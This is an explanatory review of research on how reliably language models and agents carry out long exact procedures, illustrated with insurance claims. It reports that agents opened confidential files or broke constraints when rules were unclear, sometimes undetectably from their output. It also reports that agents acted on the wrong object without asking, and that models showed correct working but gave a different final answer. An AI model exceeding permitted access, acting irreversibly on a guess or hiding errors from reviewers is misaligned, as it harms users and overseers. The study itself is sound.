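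Average accuracy also dropped by about 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the previous step. An insurance claim has this kind of long-range dependence if one limit for electronics applies to the laptop on line 3 and the camera on line 41 together.

As procedures got longer, all 15 models more often wrote out too few steps. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 54 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These figures come from counting step labels, a method that agreed with a manual check in 132 of 150 cases. A skipped step can easily cause an error that goes unnoticed, whereas a missing answer is much less dangerous because simple software can detect it. At 95 steps, roughly 34% of all attempts gave no readable answer and 46% gave a wrong one.

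### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player must move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

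In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, without tools. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Adding the Tower of Hanoi solution algorithm to the prompt made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The researchers concluded that such models do not develop reasoning skills that carry over to harder problems.

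Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but said this is why people invented computers. His main conclusion was that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the model Claude Opus. One objection was that long solutions exceed a model's output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. The limit cannot explain failures with eight disks, because that solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that models cut their answers short before they reach the limit, citing an output that broke off with a remark about length. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and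 colleagues answered that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Cutting an answer short would not make a move illegal, so the output limit explains little about puzzles of this size. Shojaee and colleagues did remove the results for more than 12 disks.

Lawsen's other main objection, that the original paper had counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures, was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, there is no solution for more than five pairs. The revised version drops these cases and notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, though three pairs need only 11 crossings.

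In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved River Crossing with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take 200 moves, but did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The number of steps was therefore a poor guide to difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks, so output length did not fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

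Researchers still disagree about what the failures mean. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models follow the right plan for many moves before they go wrong, which suggests that they fail at execution, not reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested this idea with a ten-disk version. They labelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not help, and they supplied an explicit rule for each move. Accuracy declined along the curve they expect when small errors accumulate. That supports the execution account, although a good fit doesn't rule out other causes. However, the error rate was not constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which resembles Zhao's finding that the same steps go wrong more often when more work follows them.

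Several of the best models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple moves without tools, even with instructions. Shojaee and colleagues withheld tools to test reasoning. An insurer can use any tools that help, and doesn't need to settle whether carrying out the moves counts as reasoning.

### Showing the model less

Models kept the running total correct for longer when Sinha and colleagues removed all but the most recent turns of the conversation from the context. This works only if each step depends on recent information alone. It would work for adding up a list of payouts, but not for spotting an invoice that duplicates one from 300 records earlier, unless ordinary software stores the invoices and compares them.

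Asking a model to recheck its earlier answers worked less well. Rechecking helped the Gemma3 models in early turns, but the extra text then filled the context and accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

### One step per call, with a vote

One repair is to split the procedure into single steps, each handled by a separate call to the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method to have gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Several calls attempted the same step, and the system accepted an answer once it led every other answer by $k$ votes.

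If a single attempt is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing $s$ steps without error is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

If $p$ is 0.999, a million-step run would practically never succeed without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds that a step is correct by a constant factor, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

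The researchers set the required lead at three votes. They also discarded malformed answers and any answer longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten in answers that long. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It needed more than three million calls, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

This method requires someone to know in advance how to divide the task into small steps, and a short description of the current state must contain everything the next step needs. Software must be able to tell whether two answers are the same. At every step, the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one, and repeated attempts must not keep making the same error. In a trial on 10,000 random steps of the puzzle, two runs of gpt-4.1-mini never went wrong on the same step. Majority voting barely helped, however, on Sinha and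 colleagues' running-total task, perhaps because every attempt was based on the same long history.

Voting also has to cover keeping track of steps and values. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports on models that carried out MD5, a standard algorithm for computing a checksum, through 196 dependent tool calls. A "worker" did the arithmetic and a "driver" kept track of the intermediate values. The worker rarely made mistakes, and voting could correct them. Most failed runs failed because the driver put values in the wrong order or dropped a step. In some, it jumped from step 40 to step 48. An insurer who used voting to check each multiplication, but relied on a single model to keep track of which item comes next, would leave the more error-prone part of the work unchecked.

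### Steps on which every vote is wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that step-by-step voting fails on larger versions of Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a row of red checkers and a row of blue checkers must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes 195 moves, far fewer than the million in the Hanoi run. They gave the model o4-mini the optimal strategy and had it make one move per call. With 11 checkers of each colour, it succeeded in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with voting. Even with voting, its success rate fell to 16% with 12 of each colour and zero with 13.

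Errors were concentrated on a few hard steps, where o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Taking a vote on such a step makes a wrong answer more likely. When it erred, the model usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly, often leaving out one checker from a long row of identical ones. Hanoi disks have different numbers, which may be why the model made fewer errors with them. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this. An insurance claim with 20 nearly identical lines for dining chairs might cause the same problem.

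LEAD, the proposed fix, gives the model a little more context at difficult steps. It first samples the next step several times independently and accepts the answer if all attempts agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight steps, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the move it has already accepted, and repeats the process until one answer leads by three votes. Starting earlier can help a lot with a hard step. GPT-5.2 got one hard step right half the time when it started there, and every time when it started two steps earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the 13-checker puzzle in 76% of runs.

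That success took about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting and 0.46 million for single attempts. LEAD also depends on the model's answers varying on hard steps, because it accepts a wrong answer if it is unanimous. For the largest puzzles they gave GPT-5.2 and a Qwen3 model, Pushkin and Abbé had to use 70 attempts per step to make a false consensus less likely. The hard steps were largely different for different models, so combining votes from several models might work better, but Pushkin and Abbé did not try this.

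### Writing a program instead

For many exact procedures, a model can avoid errors by writing a program, which takes far fewer tokens than working through every step. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves directly would take about 330,000 tokens. The models wrote a correct program in fewer than 5,000, with what Lawsen describes as very high accuracy, although the number of trials was small. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not reliably list the moves for eight disks.

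A program applies its rules to the sixtieth item or the ten-thousandth claim exactly as it does to the first, and the insurer can test it on old claims with known payouts before using it. But the rules must fit into code, and the inputs must be in a form the program can read. A model may still have to decide whether a sofa bed counts as furniture or bedding, or copy a price from a blurry invoice. Sinha and colleagues add that choosing and calling the right tools is itself a procedure that a model can get wrong, and Marcus warns that code from language models is not always reliable.

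When the model writes the program, it also has to make a choice wherever the rules leave a gap, such as the one about part years. The program then applies the same choice to every claim.

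## Tests of office procedures with exact outcomes

Most of those experiments used puzzles and lists of numbers, which leave little to interpret. In office procedures such as reorganising a ledger or requesting an insurer's approval, the model has to read real documents and sometimes move between systems, but software can still check most of the results.

### Edits that should cancel out

Writing an answer key for complex document edits is expensive. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids needing one by using reversible edits. In one example, the first instruction tells a model to split a non-profit organisation's accounting ledger into a separate file for each expense category. The second tells it to merge the files into a single ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes reproduces the original ledger, so any difference from the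 original is an error.

Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, Python code, recipes and crystallography. Each of its 310 work environments has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of reversible edits (usually five to ten), and related files that the model doesn't need. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the content of two documents. The recipe program ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg, but penalises a change to 800 g.

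The score is roughly the share of content that survives, so it doesn't measure step accuracy or task accuracy. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98%, but a ledger with that score could still have a wrong total. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a newer benchmark of office editing, reports both a partial score and a strict pass or fail. On four of its easy tasks, the coding agent Codex scored 90 out of 100 but failed the strict check.

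In the main DELEGATE-52 experiment, 19 models without tools each made 20 edits, in ten round trips, per environment. On average, they lost half of the content. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25%. Results varied greatly by field. 17 of the 19 models kept Python files essentially intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

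In single round trips with GPT-5.2, exact, structured documents with many numbers and repeated patterns lost only a little less than natural prose. The average score was 97% for science and engineering files, 92% for structured records such as ledgers and 90% for everyday documents.

Better models also damaged documents differently. Missing content made up about 70% of the loss for the weakest models but about a quarter for the two Claude models, where the rest was content that was still present but wrong. Wrong content is harder to notice because it doesn't make the file shorter, as a missing page does. Using another model to compare the documents did not solve this problem. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well edited documents matched the originals. For documents of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from their own programs.

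### How the damage builds up

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content after one round trip. If it had kept the same share each time, it would have had $0.968^{10}$, or 72%, after ten. It actually kept 80.9%. The other models also lost content more slowly than a constant rate would predict:

| Model | Kept after one round trip | Constant-rate prediction for ten | Kept after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
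| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short trial would have given a buyer little help in choosing between them.

Part of the slowdown comes from the design. Most environments have fewer than ten edits, so later round trips repeat earlier ones, and repeated edits do less harm than varied ones. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 kept 87% of the content when it repeated one edit ten times and 67% when the edits varied. A mix of easy and hard documents would also slow the average loss, for the same reason that the risk seemed to fall among the clean and blurry claims.

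Most of the damage came from a few bad edits, although the averages look like steady erosion. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip, and these failures accounted for more than 80% of all losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs, and at least one within ten round trips in 38%. If the risk had stayed constant, the second figure would be 49%. Since most of its runs had no critical failure, someone who inspects a few edited files could easily find nothing seriously wrong.

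Every edit took place in a fresh session, in which the model saw the current files and the new instruction but no earlier conversation. Self-conditioning through a chat history therefore can't explain the losses. The damage stayed in the document, and in each new session the model treated the damaged version as the correct starting point. Sometimes the next edit was impossible because the content it referred to had already been lost.

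An insurer can't solve this by starting a new chat for every step, because that clears the history but leaves any errors in the file. It would need to keep the original file and compare the new one with it. An experiment in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) is consistent with this. Agents recovered from an earlier error in about 50% of cases when the researchers left their record unchanged. Recovery fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the record to say the agent had entered the correct value, although the wrong one was still in place. A truthful note next to the error raised recovery to 66%, but writing such a note requires knowing the correct value.

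### Tools and the choice of edits

Without tools, a model has to write out a whole ledger again to change a few lines, and it could damage any line in the process. Laban and colleagues therefore tested four GPT models with a simple harness that let them read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with the harness, by an average of 6 points. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The researchers suggest that this is partly because tool use adds text to the context.

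The researchers acknowledge that the harness was basic. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the user simonw argued that reading and writing whole files is the same round trip with an extra step. This criticism is partly right, since GPT-5.4 wrote the files out itself for 49% of its edits, but it overlooks the option to run code, which the model used alone for another 45%. The experiment shows that access to tools isn't enough, but it gives little evidence about a harness designed to protect the parts of a file that should not change.

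The choice of edits also limits what we can conclude about exact procedures. Laban and colleagues left out edits that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they did not consider them representative of what people delegate. Every remaining edit requires some understanding of the text. They also shortened the instructions by removing anything a competent practitioner would know, so some losses may come from misreading the instructions rather than from slips in carrying them out. To limit this, they reviewed every edit on which all the models they tried scored below 80%, and rewrote or deleted those with faulty instructions.

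Judgment doesn't explain much of the variation within the benchmark, though. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on edits that involved classifying content than on others, but it also did slightly worse on edits that involved splitting and merging files, which is largely mechanical. All of these correlations were below 0.1.

Other features of the test may make the models look better or worse than they are. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which can raise the score because a partial edit is easier to reverse. Unneeded files in the context lowered the score. GPT-5.4 kept 71.5% with them and 77.8% without them. Document length had a larger effect. In a test on five fields, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% of documents of about 10,000.

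The newest model in the experiment dates from March 2026. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, kept only 14.7%. At that rate of progress, models from late 2026 probably lose much less than 25%, although the improvement may vary by field.

### Subtasks and whole tasks

*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on hospital administrators' procedures, which end in a form or a fax rather than an edited file. It has 135 tasks, written with the help of healthcare administrators, and working imitations of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. In one task, the agent has to request an insurer's approval for a treatment, using details from the patient's record, and then note the authorisation in the record.

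Each of the 135 tasks has several subtasks, 1,698 in all. Software checks 1,177 of them against the final state of the systems, and GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which involve free text. A task counts as a success only if every subtask passes. GPT-5.4 had the highest subtask success rate, 82.8%, but completed only 36 tasks (27%). Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 49 (36%). Both models used their developers' own software for operating a computer.

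Tasks average 12.6 subtasks, so the compounding formula predicts about 9% task accuracy for GPT-5.4. Its actual accuracy was three times as high, probably because its failures clustered in certain tasks and some tasks have fewer subtasks than others. Subtask success also differs slightly from step accuracy, because failing one subtask can make an agent fail a later one.

The breakdown by type is some of the more direct evidence on whether judgment or execution is harder:

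| Type of subtask | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Transferring documents | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Filling in forms | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Writing notes | 74.3% | 84.4% |
| Final actions, such as submitting a form or choosing how to handle a denied claim | 70.7% | 66.2% |
| Clinical reasoning | 61.3% | 77.0% |

These figures support the rule of thumb for single subtasks, since both agents were better at finding and copying information than at clinical reasoning. However, the reasoning subtasks have correct answers, so they are difficult but not necessarily ambiguous. For example, the agent might have to notice that an authorisation has expired or that a diagnosis doesn't match the procedure.

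Whole tasks show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent on equipment orders, failed 27% of them, even though they follow a fairly standard routine of collecting documents and faxing them to a supplier. It failed 75% of appeals and denied claims. Appeals require both more reasoning and longer sequences of actions, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Bedi and colleagues read the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and found three common problems. The agent often reached an insurer's website without details it needed from the patient's record, and rarely went back for them. It avoided downloading and uploading files. It also lost track of information from earlier steps, although it could write notes. All three are failures in carrying out a procedure, and avoiding them would not have required difficult judgment.

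The harness made a large difference. In the researchers' standard harness, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 20 tasks instead of 49, and GPT-5.4 completed 8 instead of 36. This makes it more plausible that a better harness could have changed the result on DELEGATE-52, although operating websites is different from editing documents.

Training on the procedure also helped. Bedi and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on successful examples of 100 of the tasks. It then completed 40% of the other 35, which was 23 percentage points more than before training and 14 points more than the best general-purpose model under the same conditions. These figures are imprecise because there were so few test tasks.

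### Following a written policy

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench (2024) is more like following an insurer's rulebook. An agent receives an airline's or a shop's written policy, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state, so a wrong refund is a failure even if the conversation was polite.

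*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used the airline tasks to test 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers looked for violations such as skipped identity checks and unauthorised changes. The most common violation in every model was an incorrect charge or refund, which they attribute to the difficulty of precise numerical reasoning. Newer models committed far fewer violations overall. Another model judged the violations, so the counts are less certain than the database results.

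The answer key was unreliable even for this exact procedure. An earlier audit had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous specifications, so the researchers used only the other 26. Accuracy was considerably higher on these than on the full set. Some apparent execution errors were therefore disagreements about what the policy required, or mistakes in the key.

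### Getting it right every time

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ widely in repeat consistency, or pass^5, which is the share of claims an agent gets right in all five of five runs. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of runs. If the first always succeeds on the same 60% of claims and always fails on the rest, its pass^5 is 60%. If the second has a 60% chance of success on every run, whatever the claim, its pass^5 is $0.6^5$, or about 8%.

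The distinction matters for oversight because an insurer can learn which claims the first agent gets wrong and send those to a person. But the second agent may process a claim correctly in a test and then get the same claim wrong on the next run.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also defines a measure called outcome consistency. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, the score is the average of

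$$(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task where it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 on one where it succeeds in three runs out of five. This keeps consistency separate from accuracy, so pass^k is the better measure for someone who needs correct results.

The researchers ran each task five times, setting the temperature to zero wherever the developer allowed it. Outcome consistency was still low across all the models. Even at temperature zero, small differences in how a busy server does its arithmetic can change the output. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench between early 2024 and mid-2026, but barely improved on GAIA, a set of more open-ended research tasks. This may be because structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

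For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or reordering a string of letters. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. Models answered each question six times, without tools. From these six answers, the researchers estimated pass^4, the chance that four attempts at the same question would all be right. A question with five correct answers out of six scores one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong answer.

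| Model | One try | All four tries at one question | All 16 tries at a family of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged only 86% on the strictest measure. Requiring repeated correct answers explains little of that drop. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would answer a question correctly four times in a row about 91% of the time, but it does so 97.5% of the time. It nearly always gets a given question either right every time or wrong every time, so taking a vote among its repeated answers would correct very few errors.

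Most of the drop comes from requiring success on all four variants. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its family, and most failing families had just one problem question. Varied test cases are therefore more informative than repeated runs. An insurer that tests one claim 50 times would learn how the model handles that claim, but much less about how it handles a claim with a different address and the items in another order.

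These percentages don't describe ordinary office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Visual mistakes made up 73% of wrong answers. On the families of short, text-based calculation and rule-following questions, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% on the strictest measure. A model that works from clean data may therefore be much more reliable than one that has to read photographed receipts. People got 91% of the original questions right without a calculator, but they tried each question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

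The results on calculation and rules also depend on how much reasoning the model is set to do. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on these families fell from 97.5% at high effort to 55.1% at low effort, while its score on visual questions hardly changed. An organisation that lowers the setting to save money could make a dependable procedure unreliable without changing the model or the instructions.

The smallest, fastest models made 111 of the 132 errors in simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer, so a reviewer who read only the working would have missed the error.

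## The same task with clear and with unclear instructions

Hospital appeals differ from equipment orders in many ways, so a difference in success rates between them could have several causes. A matched design rules out most of these by giving an agent the same task twice and changing only the instructions. For example, a tester can run the same insurance claim once with the rule about part years and once without it. Any systematic difference in success then comes from the instructions. This is the closest researchers have come to directly testing the rule of thumb, but it covers only cases where somebody could supply the missing information. Decisions on which experts disagree even with full information need another kind of test.

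### Six ways to leave something out

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, such as filtering bank transactions, setting permissions on a folder and scheduling a meeting. Each task has one version with full instructions. In each of the other six, either the goal (what to produce), the context (which sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) are ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full instructions are to count the lines in a file and submit the number. When the goal is ambiguous, the agent is asked for "a suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, the agent gets only the file's location and a list of things not to touch.

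Five models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3) ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. All the models had tools, and each run was limited to five minutes. Software checked completion (the right output, produced through the required steps) separately from compliance (no use of forbidden tools or data). A run succeeded only if it passed both checks.

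| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Success (both) | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 10.8% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 23.5% |
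| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Agents that succeeded in about three-quarters of runs with full instructions succeeded in only a quarter to a third when one part was ambiguous. Each kind of gap in the instructions lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks. By the break-even formula, an ambiguous goal lowered success as much as adding about 110 steps at a step accuracy of 99%, or 1,100 at 99.9%.

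Unclear goals and context mostly led to unfinished work, which is fairly easy to notice. But when constraints were unclear, 39% of runs completed the task and violated a constraint, compared with 0.5% under full instructions. In one task, Huang and colleagues compared twelve runs of a DeepSeek model. It produced the same report, byte for byte, in all twelve but had opened confidential files in some of them, so a reviewer who read only the report could not have found the violation.

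The ranking of the models changed too. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions but the lowest average success rates across the six versions with gaps. An insurer that chooses a model by testing it with full instructions could therefore choose the wrong one for its real claims.

### Lost information or poor judgment?

Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full instructions, including the parts they had withheld from the agent. The effect is clearest where constraints were missing. In the scheduling task, the full instructions forbid the agent to open a protected profile or a "validation packet", and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private data and credentials. The version with missing constraints drops both warnings and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". An agent that opened the packet was following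 its instructions but still failed. The 0% success rate is therefore poor evidence about the agents' judgment, since a new employee with the same instructions might have done no better.

Asking for help also counted against the agents. When the goal is missing, the sensible response is to ask for it, and agents did so in 32% of the runs with no goal. Nobody replied, and nearly all of these runs failed. They account for about 30 percentage points of that condition's 87.5% failure rate.

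The ambiguous versions are fairer because the agent has something to interpret. The scheduling task with ambiguous constraints still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material, but it describes the two protected files as part of the final submission. A cautious agent could leave them alone or ask. Even so, the score measures agreement with one particular intention. Huang and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so their results don't show how much of the drop from 76.5% to 33.7% comes from poor judgment and how much would happen to anyone working from the same text.

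### Acting on a guess

An agent that can't know the right answer may still recognize that it doesn't know. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or undoing a release. They worded each job in 32 ways, varying how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely the user identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a system that other people rely on. The environment and the correct action stayed the same. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-V4 and could act without confirmation.

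How clearly the instructions identified the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agents acted, the share that did exactly the right thing fell from 67.9% when the instructions named a unique target to 8.6% when a phrase such as "the old one" fitted several objects. The share that changed a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Yet the agents acted in 60% of runs with the vaguest target, compared with 71% when it was unique. They could see the candidates and could have asked which one the user wanted, so going ahead was a failure of judgment that the missing information doesn't excuse.

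Higher stakes did not make the agents more careful. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording suggested a contained system and in 64.0% when it suggested a shared one. An organisation therefore can't count on these models to be more careful on their own before a high-stakes action.

Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the share is 27% to 46%. They also accept only one safe action per job, so a few of these violations may be defensible choices.

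### Noticing a gap and asking about it

Agents might fail to ask about a gap in their instructions because they don't notice it, or because they notice it and carry on. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate the two with 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models tested recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often in 60% to 80% of cases. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered. Even those that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when the researchers added relevant passages from Wikipedia.

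"Knowing" may be too strong a word, though. Most of the models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, and a model that calls most questions ambiguous will label many ambiguous ones correctly without identifying what is unclear about them. The models were also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the best. The low rate of asking is a more reliable finding.

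Agents on newer models do ask clarifying questions, but how often depends heavily on the model and the harness. In the runs of Ji and colleagues, the rate ranged from 1.7% with DeepSeek-V4 to 44.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in its developer's harness and in 11% in another. The difference was larger in AM-Bench, where one DeepSeek model asked in 47% of its runs with gaps in one harness and in 3% in another. An insurer that changes only its harness could therefore lose most of its agent's questions.

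The kind of gap also matters. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every question had received a complete answer. For each run that contained a question, they substituted the same agent's average result under full instructions.

| Instructions | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
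| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimate is generous because it also excludes any violation the agent committed before asking. Success is still below 37% in every row because agents asked no questions in most runs. They asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one, probably because they can at least try to interpret a vague phrase. They rarely asked about constraints. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it has never seen, so whoever writes the instructions has to include it.

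Models fail more often when a task has several gaps in its instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) put multiple gaps into each of its software and database tasks, and an agent could pass only by resolving all of them. With complete information, models passed 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to judge for themselves when to ask, they passed 4% to 24%, although they had a tool for asking. Part of this drop comes from having several gaps in each task, since each gap is one more chance to fail. Training that rewarded well-aimed questions improved a 32-billion-parameter model, so the weakness isn't permanent.

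### How much an answer recovers

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when someone answers an agent's questions. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three benchmarks and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions. They scored the agents by pass@3, which counts a task as passed if at least one of three runs succeeds and is much more lenient than repeat consistency.

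| Model and type of task | Full instructions | Gap, no questions | Gap, questions allowed | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, tool use | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2, code repair | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code repair | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, simulated office work | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |

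On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 regained 31 of the 53 points it had lost. On code repair, GPT-5.2 recovered completely, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked questions and gained nothing. The models recovered least on the simulated office work, which is closest to what an insurer does.

The size of the initial drop is less informative because task selection largely determined it. Pu and colleagues kept only tool-use tasks that three reference models could pass with full instructions, which explains the scores of 100%. For half of the set, they then chose versions that agents had always failed in trials without the missing information, so scores near 50% were to be expected.

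Questions also take up the user's time. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its tool-use runs, even though agents had reliably filled the gap by themselves in a fifth of the versions. Telling the agent that the user is busy helps to some extent. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, ready to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs and its partial-credit score rose by 25.6 points. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked less than half as many questions (124) and still got about two-thirds of the improvement (16.7 points).

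The problem grows when one person answers questions from many agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation mathematically and finds that agents may ask sooner when they have more work they can do without the answer, which increases the demand on the person. An insurer with hundreds of claims in progress would do better to fill common gaps in its rules in advance. For example, adding a sentence about part years would keep agents from asking the same question in every claim.

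These results support part of the rule of thumb, since agents handle gaps in instructions badly and a person can help. But the person who helps knows what was intended and tells the agent before or during the run. A reviewer who sees only the finished payout may be unable to tell that the agent had to choose between two readings.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

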